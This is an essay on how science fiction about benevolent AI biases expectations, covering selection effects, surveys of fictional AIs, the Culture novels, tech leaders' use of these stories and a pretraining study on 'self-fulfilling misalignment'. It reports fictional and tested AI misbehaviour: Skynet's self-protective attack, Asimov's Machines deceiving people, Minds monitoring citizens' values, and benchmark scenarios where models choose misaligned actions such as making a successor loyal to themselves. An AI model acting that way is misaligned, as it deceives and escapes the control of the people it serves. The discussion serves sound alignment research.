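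| Departure | Protected once the machine has gone | Protected if people had preferred the machine's company | Mostly protected, though people lose help they relied on |
| Removal from the setting | Protected, mostly for rulers and generals | Hardly affected | Protected from the machine, but not from other people |
| Frontier setting | Protected away from home | Hardly affected | Depends on the machines at home |
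| Care shown as horror | Lost, unless someone switches the machine off | Often damaged | Lost, and the story is about losing it |

Most of the plot devices keep only a handful of people important to history. That suits an adventure story, where someone has to win the war. Most people already live without this kind of importance, and it is the hardest kind to defend when a machine could save more lives.

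Stories seldom need a plot device to keep humans relevant as friends and family, because people want a particular person in those roles. The exception is a machine that is better company than any human, as Samantha is for Theodore in *Her* until she leaves.

Most people would probably fight hardest to keep control over their own lives, and self-restraint is the device that protects that control most directly. In the Culture nothing is compulsory, and citizens can refuse anything a Mind offers. But if Kulveit is right, that freedom isn't secure unless people also keep some influence over what the machines do. Banks wrote that when the people aboard a ship suggest a detour to watch a supernova, even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen". A passenger could find out whether the ship was pretending only by asking for something it didn't want to do.

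## What human-centred fiction can tell us about life with aligned AI

In most science fiction about a powerful, kindly machine, people still settle what happens. Writers chose those futures largely for that reason, which creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises when somebody picked the cases we see for a reason connected with what we want to learn. Counting swimmers at the deep end of a pool would overstate how many people can swim in the same way. These stories are therefore weak evidence that people would stay in charge, even if each new one seems to add a little support.

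### The traveller who lost his hardware

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that more than half the time, when he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films, but they argued as if the nuclear war in *Terminator* had happened on another planet and might happen on Earth.

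Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Somebody had claimed that Vinge didn't expect links between brains and computers to make people much cleverer, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced of the time travellers in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), who doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that Tunç is a fictional character, so we know only that Vinge chose to depict him that way, for reasons that may have had little to do with what Vinge expected. The choice is especially weak evidence because Vinge openly described how he and his colleagues held superhuman minds back to keep their stories intelligible.

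Yudkowsky also argued that even the most careful novelist isn't forecasting, because a forecaster can spread probability over several outcomes and a novelist has to pick one. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45 per cent. A novel that makes twenty independent guesses about the future, each 90 per cent likely to be right, has about a 12 per cent chance of getting them all right.

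His most interesting point is that most of the work of forecasting goes into finding the claims worth considering. He measured this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. In his example, the idea that AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is a claim a hundred bits long. A forecaster would need about ninety-eight bits of evidence to have a reason to consider it, and only a handful more to be nearly certain of it. Someone who takes the idea from the film is considering it without those first ninety-eight bits.

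Asking whether a friendly superintelligence would be more like Samantha in *Her* or a Mind in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels leaves out other possibilities, such as a machine with no personality, thousands of specialised machines that nobody sees as characters, or something no screenwriter has used. Yudkowsky thought the worst damage from borrowing a writer's imagination was that people stop using their own. But he didn't measure how much a film shifts anyone's estimates, so the size of the effect is a guess.

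### Bostrom's boring futures

Bostrom had described a related problem five years earlier in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that if films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should suspect ourselves of overestimating the probability of futures that make a good story. He called this good-story bias. As an example, he asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nobody to replace it. Such an ending "wouldn't be much fun to watch", he wrote, but it may be much more probable than one in which heroes beat off an army of robots.

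Later films somewhat support him. *Melancholia* (2011) and *Don't Look Up* (2021) both end with the destruction of the Earth, but the characters know for some time what is coming, which gives them something to do during the film.

Bostrom advised people who accept that they have this bias to put more confidence in boring hypotheses and less in dramatic ones. In some boring futures with aligned AI, machines run the hospitals and power stations well and people spend Tuesday afternoon at choir practice. In others, people keep control through committees that read an AI's report, send back questions and vote. Novelists avoid both kinds. His advice is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that a hero would save the city than to doubt that people would keep any say.

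### How much the selection could matter

The argument can be made precise with three quantities. Let s be the share of plausible aligned futures in which humans stay decisive. Let r be how many times likelier such a future is to become a published story than a future in which they don't. Let f be the share of stories about aligned AI in which humans stay decisive. Then

f = rs / (rs + 1 − s)

The term rs stands for the stories about decisive humans, and 1 − s for the others. Solving for s gives

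s = f / (f + r(1 − f))

Suppose that humans are decisive in 95 per cent of the stories. Nobody has counted, so this figure and the ones that follow are only illustrations.

| r: how many times likelier a future with decisive humans is to become a story | s: share of plausible futures with decisive humans, if f is 95% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

We can check the middle row with a thousand plausible futures, 490 of which have decisive humans. If writers turn a fifth of those 490 into stories, and one in a hundred of the other 510, they produce 98 stories with decisive humans and about 5 without, so about 95 per cent of the stories have decisive humans. If humans are decisive in only 160 of the thousand futures, but writers use all 160 and again one in a hundred of the rest, they produce 160 stories with decisive humans and about 8 without,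 which is also about 95 per cent. A reader who knows only the stories can't tell these two situations apart.

So we can infer little about the future from f unless we know r, which depends on how stories work. If Banks is right that nobody can write an interesting novel about a utopia, r is enormous, but it is much smaller if Le Guin is right that a novel can hold people and things together without a fight. This disagreement could move the answer from about half to almost nothing.

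A change in f over time wouldn't be conclusive either. *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* and *Friendship Is Optimal* reached readers online, without a publisher having to risk money on them. If more writers publish this way, stories in which the machine does everything may become more common because r has fallen, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

The formula also overstates how much fiction can tell us, because it treats stories as independent draws from the plausible futures. Writers copy one another and successful films get sequels, so many stories aren't independent. Some of the best-known stories are set in futures that hardly anyone thinks plausible, such as Vinge's galaxy with its zones of thought, and these shouldn't count towards s.

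### What researchers have counted

Scholars have surveyed fictional AI several times, and their work might seem the natural place to look for f. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some fictional and some not. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

- a much longer life, and the loss of one's identity
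- a life free of work, and becoming redundant
- having one's desires fulfilled, and people becoming redundant to each other
- power over others, and machines that turn against us

In Cave and Dihal's account, control connects each hope with its fear. Two of their pairs, ease with obsolescence and gratification with alienation, closely fit the stories about total care. Underhill, whose robots take away his tools, and the passengers of the Axiom, who never look up from their screens, have the ease and gratification that people hoped for.

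Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, studied 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Seven experts from the association of Japanese science fiction writers helped choose them, and 107 of the 115 come from Japan or the United States. The researchers recorded twenty facts about each AI, such as its name and energy source, and used eleven of these to sort the AIs statistically into four groups: 46 human-like characters, 26 "buddies" such as talking vehicles, 25 infrastructure systems and 18 simple machines.

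The infrastructure group comes closest to superintelligence. It scored highest for general ability, and its systems' most common job was managing facilities. Every example dates from 1970 or later. The group includes Skynet, the computer that starts the war in *Terminator*, but it still scored 0.82 for friendliness on a scale from zero to one, about the same as the human-like characters. Differences in friendliness between the groups were not statistically significant.

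These numbers can't stand in for f, because the experts wanted variety. When several AIs were similar, they included only the original. That makes sense for mapping which types exist, but it hides how common each type is.

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) analysed 565 pages of plot synopses for 113 films about robots and AI found in the Internet Movie Database, using software that groups passages by vocabulary. The largest of the six groups, with 27 per cent of the text that the software could classify, comes mostly from *Terminator* and similar films, and its typical words include "grab", "fire", "door" and "shoot". The second, with 22 per cent, features helpful AI and comes mainly from *Star Wars*, and its typical words include "ship", "fight", "escape" and "rebel". So even the friendly machines appear mostly in battles, which fits good-story bias, though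 a long synopsis of an action film counts for more in this analysis than a short one of a quiet film.

*Robots in movies* (2024) analysed the content of 34 films and franchises, looking at common plot patterns and how people and robots get along. Oliveira and Yadollahi, who worked on it, reported that films tend to portray social robots in a very polarised way.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) assembled the largest collection, *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a language model recall moments in 824 works when an AI or robot made an important decision, and turned these into more than nine thousand questions about what it should have done. They reported that the fictional machines did what people would want only 21.2 per cent of the time. That figure is based on six works and three human raters. The six include *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the play *R.U.R.*, in which robots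 wipe out humanity, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which isn't fiction.

The model also got some plots wrong. It explained Skynet's attack as a logical attempt to save the planet, although in the film Skynet is protecting itself. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledged this error and noted that science fiction probably reflects the need to make something people will pay for. Their method would almost inevitably miss a capability ceiling, because a list of decisions can include a machine's choice to hold back but not an ability that nobody in the story thought of using.

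None of the categories in these studies covers the machine's departure, unexplained limits or self-restraint. Cave and Dihal's eight hopes and fears describe what people want or dread from the machine. Osawa and colleagues came nearest with friendliness and independence from humans, but concluded that independence didn't suit a numerical scale. Peiro and colleagues recorded eleven facts about each film, such as its budget and its director's gender, but none about what becomes of the AI. To estimate f, researchers could take a random sample of stories with a benevolent and very capable machine and have two people independently note whether the machine leaves, what it could do but doesn't, and who makes the decision that ends the plot. That study would not supply r.

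### Robots that stand for people

Some stories shouldn't go into such a count, because their robots stand for something else. TU Wien's *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* imagines a film in which people keep robots as household slaves and the hero has to overcome his prejudice against them. It flatly denies that such a film makes us think about future robots, because the robots represent underprivileged humans. *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (Hermann, 2020) reads *Ex Machina*, a film about an inventor who locks up a female-looking robot, as a story about suppression and deception by men. *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (Hermann, 2024), an opinion piece, raises the concern that archetypes from popular culture shape how people see AI in general.

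Osawa and colleagues thought that most of the human-like AIs, the largest group in their sample, served as a metaphor for humans. Reading AI characters this way explains some limits on their abilities better than any technical excuse does. If C-3PO is a nervous butler, it makes no sense to ask why nobody uses him to plan the war, because planning wars is not a butler's job.

However, TU Wien's flat denial goes too far, because a story can be about both people and AI. Williamson called his humanoids a metaphor for a society that restricts the individual, but he also wrote them as machines with a directive, and the fault in that directive is worth studying whatever they stand for. Banks's Minds are hard to read as stand-ins for people, since he gave a reason for expecting real AIs to behave roughly as they do.

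### Reading the Culture as a dystopia

The 2025 essay that called Special Circumstances a sham went much further. Its author had heard people ask for more fiction about good outcomes from superintelligence, modelled on the Culture, and decided to read the novels against Banks's obvious intentions. In a footnote, the author adopted the rule of explaining everything from inside the fictional universe and never by what the narrative needs.

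The Culture has trillions of citizens, yet they seem remarkably alike. There are apparently no psychopaths, so the Culture has to recruit an outsider when it wants one, and its cults are tame. Anyone could use the available technology to raise an army of obedient clones, but nobody does. From this, the author concluded that somebody must be controlling the population, perhaps through extremely subtle propaganda but more probably by altering people's genes.

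The author argued that intelligence alone can't be what makes the Minds kind, because other superintelligences in the novels don't share their values. A few Minds go wrong, and the rest destroy them. From this the author inferred that the Minds keep order by force and monitoring, and that the first Minds' values have been fixed ever since. The humans end up as pampered pets with no influence.

The table sets some of these inferences beside the ordinary reasons a novelist would have.

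| What the novels show | Why a novelist might write it that way | What the essay's author inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Humans go on missions that an artificial body could do better | Readers want a hero of human size | The secret service is a sham, or a tool of propaganda |
| Nearly everything interesting happens outside the Culture | Banks picked the violent parts because they made vivid stories | The Minds' control at home is absolute |
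| Citizens have much the same values | Background characters get a few lines each | Somebody has altered them |
| The Minds meddle abroad lightly and unevenly | Full intervention would end the plot | They are following values fixed long ago |

The footnote turns each entry in the first column into evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in ten chance that the Minds manipulate their citizens, then notices that nothing interesting ever happens at home. If 90% of manipulated societies are that quiet but only 5% of free ones are, the chance of manipulation rises to two in three. But if the reader remembers that Banks would have set his books elsewhere in either case, the quiet is equally likely in a free Culture and a manipulated one, and the chance stays at one in ten. The numbers are invented, but the two answers differ only because the first rules out the novelist's choice of setting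 as an explanation.

This is fair as a game, and the author presented it as a hobby. It also exposes a real weakness, since Banks never explained very convincingly why the Minds don't send doubles. But one can explain this without accusing anyone, by saying that Banks needed Zakalwe for the story.

The essay also rests on the doubtful premise that most of the novels take the point of view of Culture members and so accept the Culture's ideology. *Consider Phlebas* follows an enemy of the Culture, *Use of Weapons* a hired outsider and *Look to Windward* mostly foreign visitors.

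Some readers who replied applied this conclusion about the novels to the present. One agreed that the humans are pets, well loved and powerless, and argued that if this is the best outcome anyone can imagine, people should think carefully before building such machines. That reader also believed that nobody will manage to align a superintelligence reliably. The case for caution has to rest on that belief, because the comparison to pets is drawn from a series of adventure stories.

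### Uses that survive the objection

The selection effect makes claims about how likely something is unreliable, but it matters much less for claims about what is possible, because those need only one example, however the writer chose it. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) quotes the novelist Chen Qiufan, who thought that speculative stories have "the capacity to serve as a warning". It also mentions the danger that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI.

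Stories are particularly good at exposing gaps in a description of aligned AI or the society around it. Iceman's CelestAI is meant to satisfy everybody's values, but she reaches a planet whose inhabitants her maker's definition doesn't cover. Wright's machines may not use force, but that rule doesn't stop them from filling worlds with copies of one soldier. In Banks's society, where everything is free, people start trading when a concert has too few seats. A philosopher could have found each of these gaps without a plot. But a novelist has to decide what happens in specific situations, which tends to reveal what the description left out.

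Fiction can also bring out what people value, and readers' disagreements are more useful for this than the book itself. In the comments under the 2025 essay, several people argued about the Culture's custom of dying by choice after a few centuries. One was appalled and compared it to a rich civilisation not bothering to treat cancer. Another replied that a society which regards minds as inviolable has to believe people who say they have had enough. A third suspected that after five hundred years people might wear out their ability to feel much about anything. These readers disagree about when kindness justifies overruling someone, and people would disagree about that even without Banks's novels.

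This is roughly how Yudkowsky used the Culture himself in 2008, a year after he warned against fictional evidence.

### Striking out the plot

A reader who wants more than that can sort the details of a story by how badly the author needed them. In terms of the formula, the aim is to find details for which r is close to one, so that the needs of the story neither put them in nor kept them out. The procedure has four steps:

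1. List what the story shows about life with the machine, one detail at a time.
2. Strike out whatever the plot would collapse without, including anything that produces the danger, the secret or the need for a human hero.
3. Strike out whatever is there for contrast, or because readers of the genre expect it.
4. Treat what remains as the author's own opinion, worth as much as any thoughtful person's guess.

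The second step removes much of *The Player of Games*. The Minds' reliance on Gurgeh goes because the plot requires a human player, and the blackmail goes because the plot requires him to travel. His boredom goes too, because a contented Gurgeh would not have been tempted to cheat, and there would have been no novel. This matters because readers sometimes cite his boredom as proof that life in a utopia is dull. The third step removes the cruelty of the Empire of Azad and some of the ease of life at home, since Banks was contrasting the two.

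In Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh's friend Yay takes up designing landscapes for their Orbital, though the Mind in charge could presumably do it better. The story would work just as well if she did nothing. People can also leave behind the terminals that would call for help if they fell off a cliff. Banks seems to have thought that people would still make things, and would sometimes want to be out of reach, even with a Mind at their service.

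The most revealing example came up in replies to the 2025 essay. In Banks's *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh stops speaking Marain, the Culture's language, during his long stay in the empire. The Minds designed Marain to influence how its speakers think. The drone travelling with him has been watching for changes in his values, and it gets him to speak Marain again. This partly serves the plot, because Gurgeh has to face the emperor as a representative of his own society. But Banks could have done that with a letter from home, without a language designed to shape thought or a drone that monitors an adult's values.

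So the procedure gives the suspicious reading some support, and it is better evidence than the missing avatars or the distant settings. It suggests that Banks, who would gladly have lived in the Culture, expected kind machines to look after their citizens' values as well as their health. It isn't evidence of whether real machines would do so. When reminded of the passage, the essay's author admitted having forgotten it and conceded that the Minds might rely on subtle propaganda more than the essay had supposed.

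## How AI developers and AI training make use of these stories

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, ends his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by discussing *The Player of Games*. Most of the essay is about what powerful AI could do for medicine, poor countries, government and work in the five to ten years after it arrives. Amodei then recalls how Gurgeh beats the emperor at the empire's own game, and concludes that the Culture's values win even in a contest designed for ruthless people. In a passage quoted in the MetaFilter post *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), he calls those values "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force".

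Amodei takes the values from Banks's *The Player of Games* but leaves out the machines' need for a human agent. The Minds secretly arrange Gurgeh's victory, partly by blackmailing him. That looks more like one big decision than the million small ones Amodei credits. He may be right that fairness and cooperation win in the long run, but the novel isn't evidence for it, because Banks decided who would win the game.

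The essay's title comes from a poem by Richard Brautigan in which machines watch over people and animals in a meadow. The blog Continuations found in the title and the Culture paragraphs "a deep longing for a submission to gods". I doubt the ending supports this, because someone who longed to submit would be more drawn to the Hub in *Look to Windward*, which looks after a whole Orbital, than to a man who wins a game.

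### "her"

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that people could talk to aloud, and Sam Altman, who runs the company, posted the single word "her". According to VentureBeat, he had also liked a post by someone who was watching the film *Her* to prepare for the event.

Altman's one-word post didn't explain what he meant, but he had said what he admired about *Her* at a conference the previous September. He praised "the whole interaction models of how people use AI" and called them "incredibly prophetic" (Global Nerdy, 2024). So he seems to have been thinking mainly of how Theodore talks to Samantha as he would to a person.

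The post caused trouble because Scarlett Johansson voices Samantha. *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (Gerut, 2024) reports her account that Altman asked her in September 2023 to be the voice of ChatGPT and she turned him down. After the launch, she thought one of the voices, Sky, sounded very like hers, and OpenAI paused it. Altman replied that Sky was another actor's voice and that nobody had meant it to resemble Johansson's.

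Altman drew on the companionship in *Her* but not the AI's departure. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released a successor, then restored the older model for paying users within days because so many had complained. The company made both decisions, whereas the AI in the film chooses to leave.

### Musk recommends the novels

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, has cited Iain Banks for years. SpaceX named its floating landing platforms after ships in Banks's Culture novels. In a 2018 post quoted by The Freethinker, Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind described by Iain Banks". In 2024 he told the VivaTech conference that AI would probably bring "space socialism" of the kind Banks described, according to Language Log's *The future of AI*.

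In July 2026 Elon Musk discussed the future with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. He predicted "amazing abundance" within ten years, with work optional and a "universal high income" for everyone, according to the magazine's article, which Hindustan Times carried as *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*. When he offered Iain M. Banks's novels as a picture of the society he wanted, Minton Beddoes reminded him that Banks was a socialist. Musk then said he dreamed more of a world like *Star Trek*, according to *Economist*, a report in HuffPost's Greek edition. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, found this the most illuminating part of the interview because Musk acknowledged that his ideas about the impact of AI came straight from Banks.

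Musk has also recommended the Culture novels online. In one post, he wrote that AI and robots would let everyone who wanted a penthouse have one, and told people to read the novels for a better idea of that future. Diário de Notícias' *A “Cultura” de amanhãs pós-escassez vendida por Musk e outros 'technolords'* includes a Portuguese translation of the post.

Musk draws on the abundance in Banks's Culture stories, but Banks set most of them at the Culture's frontier and kept the abundance in the background. A reader who follows the advice and starts with *Consider Phlebas* will learn very little about how the Culture houses people. Musk also wants the government to pay the high income by cheque, while the Culture has no money. Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) had already accused him of misreading the books.

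Musk is more candid than Amodei or Altman about who would be in charge. In *Elon Musk's version* (2026), Il Foglio's AI-produced summary of an interview with him, he predicts that humans will not be in charge and finds it hard to imagine chimpanzees leading a civilisation more intelligent than they are. According to Diário de Notícias, he has also argued that people should merge with technology through brain implants so that AIs don't treat them as pets.

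His version leaves out the machines' self-restraint. Culture citizens can vote, refuse the Minds' help and keep their thoughts private, but only because the Minds choose to let them. Humans have no such arrangement with chimpanzees. A promise of penthouses doesn't address whether the machines will restrain themselves, and a great deal depends on that if humans are no longer in charge.

### Adding AI stories to the training text

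Fiction is also part of the text that language models learn from. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, including novels, film plots and arguments about *Terminator*. In post-training, developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. If the AIs in the pretraining text mostly lie and seize power, a model told that it is an AI might predict that it should do the same. The researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025.

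Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is small by current standards, and each learned from about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Only the material about AI differed:

- The first model got ordinary text.
- The second got text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The filter caught about 9 per cent of the documents in the main stage.
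- The third got ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave badly when the stakes are high. These made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- The fourth got the same amount of invented text in which AIs face such situations and behave well.

Other language models wrote the invented documents as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one situation, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered the situations drawn from articles about AI safety but not those drawn from textbooks, so the textbook situations tested whether any effect would carry over to topics the documents hadn't covered. The table shows how often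 each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Text about AI in training | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training on examples of good AIs helped far more than training on examples of bad AIs hurt, and more than leaving AI out of the training data did. Post-training reduced the difference between the models but did not remove it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on examples of good AIs. Those examples lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

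Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on examples of bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later. But when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. The experiment gives some reason to worry about what models are trained on, but it doesn't show that more films like *The Terminator* would make them worse.

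The study has other limits. Its models chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools, and Tice and colleagues say their models are too weak for the harder test. They lacked the resources to repeat each training run from different random starting points. Their post-training was also simpler than what the large companies use, and it focused more on misuse by people than on deception by the model.

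### Huckleberry Finn with an AI companion

Most of the helpful documents were short, around 740 tokens on average, and resembled dense articles explaining what an AI did in some situation and why, rather than conventional stories. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of real stories, which are more relevant to the question of how fiction affects models.

The first collection contained 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a good AI. In *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, Huck gets a happy and steadfast AI companion. The rewritten works averaged about 170,000 tokens, the length of a substantial novel. The second collection contained 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous character who was identified only by a special marker and followed a list of principles. Tice and colleagues added each collection to a late stage of training, using models whose earlier training data included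 little else about AI.

Both did much worse than the short documents, although the rewritten novels contained more text. Tice and colleagues suggest several reasons for this, including that most of a novel is scenery and plot, that the short documents resembled the test questions, and that a small model may be unable to apply the example of a friendly companion in a low-stakes adventure to a decision about its own shutdown. But when the researchers told the model that it was the marked character, it chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did.

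The good AIs in these stories were often supporting characters, as C-3PO and the Enterprise's computer are. That role can be awkward to write in a retelling of *Huckleberry Finn*. In the book's most famous moment, Huck, who has been taught that helping a slave escape is a sin, decides to go to hell rather than betray his friend Jim. A wise and kind AI on the raft would have told him much earlier that slavery is wrong, so whoever rewrites the book has to keep the AI quiet for a while or lose the scene.

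Tice and colleagues didn't compare stories about good machines that leave, hide or hold back with stories about ones that stay and help openly, so the effect of these devices on a model's behaviour is unknown. Some of the short documents do show AIs holding back, since the aligned choice may be to decline power or accept being shut down. But those AIs are showing restraint towards the people who control them. A model might learn something quite different from a story about a ship that could stop a plague but lets it run its course on principle.

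Some of these stories might teach models harmful lessons. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines deceive people for their own good, and Susan Calvin approves. A model that learned from her would do badly on questions about deception. Researchers could test such guesses fairly easily by rewriting the same novels in three versions, in which the companion stays, leaves, or refuses to help on principle, and then training a separate model on each version.

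### Prizes for hopeful films

Other people commission hopeful stories for human audiences. The largest effort so far is probably the Future Vision XPRIZE, which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launched in 2026 because he was tired of dystopias. Fortune (2026) put the total at $3.5 million, including $2.5 million to produce a full-length film from the winner's idea. Google is a partner through 100 ZEROS, its film initiative, along with the talent company Range Media Partners. The website for Moonshots, the event where the judges announced the winner, also lists backers such as Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz. Several of these people and companies sell AI or invest in it, and the writer Daniel Pinchbeck called the competition "marketing designed to promote the possible benefits of technology and AI".

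The organisers' stated reason is that "the future almost always arrives first as a story", as Moonshots puts it, with the submarine and the video call as examples. Both were later built, and a fair test would also count fictional inventions that have never been built, such as the faster-than-light ships in half the works discussed so far.

XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* calls for "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity’s technology-enabled future" in three minutes or less, but doesn't specify what role people should play. *Future Vision XPRIZE*, a blog post about fifty of the entries, interprets the task as showing a future where "humanity faces real danger and still figures something out". An entrant who reads it that way will make humans decisive before inventing anything else, which raises r in the selection formula. One of the judges, Rod Roddenberry, is the son of *Star Trek*'s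 creator, and *Star Trek*'s hopeful future has always had human captains and obedient computers.

Google also supported an earlier contest, the AI Film Award, with a million-dollar prize from the 1 Billion Followers Summit, a Dubai event for online creators. According to Google's *The Global AI Film Award is now accepting applications*, films had to use the company's AI tools and fit one of two themes. One theme, "Rewrite Tomorrow", was for films with an optimistic view of the future.

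In September 2026, the XPRIZE judges gave the main prize, from more than 2,500 entries, to *The Gifted*, which an independent filmmaker who calls himself Jeff Synthesized made alone with the help of AI. In the film, an eleven-year-old boy rebuilds his dead mother from her messages, voice and diary. His creation wakes up, spreads through the town's networks and, according to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), "quietly cares for his entire community". The Albanian report *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese*, from 24-ore, adds that his creation never gives orders and only asks.

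The winning film relies on the machine's self-restraint. The boy loves his mother and builds the machine, and the townspeople are apparently there to be looked after and to answer its questions. This machine is gentler than Williamson's humanoids, and its restraint is the kind that would matter most in real life. A short film doesn't have to show what the machine does when somebody says no, or whether everyone in the town knows it is there, though Williamson might have wanted to know both. Synthesized will have more room for such questions in the full-length version.
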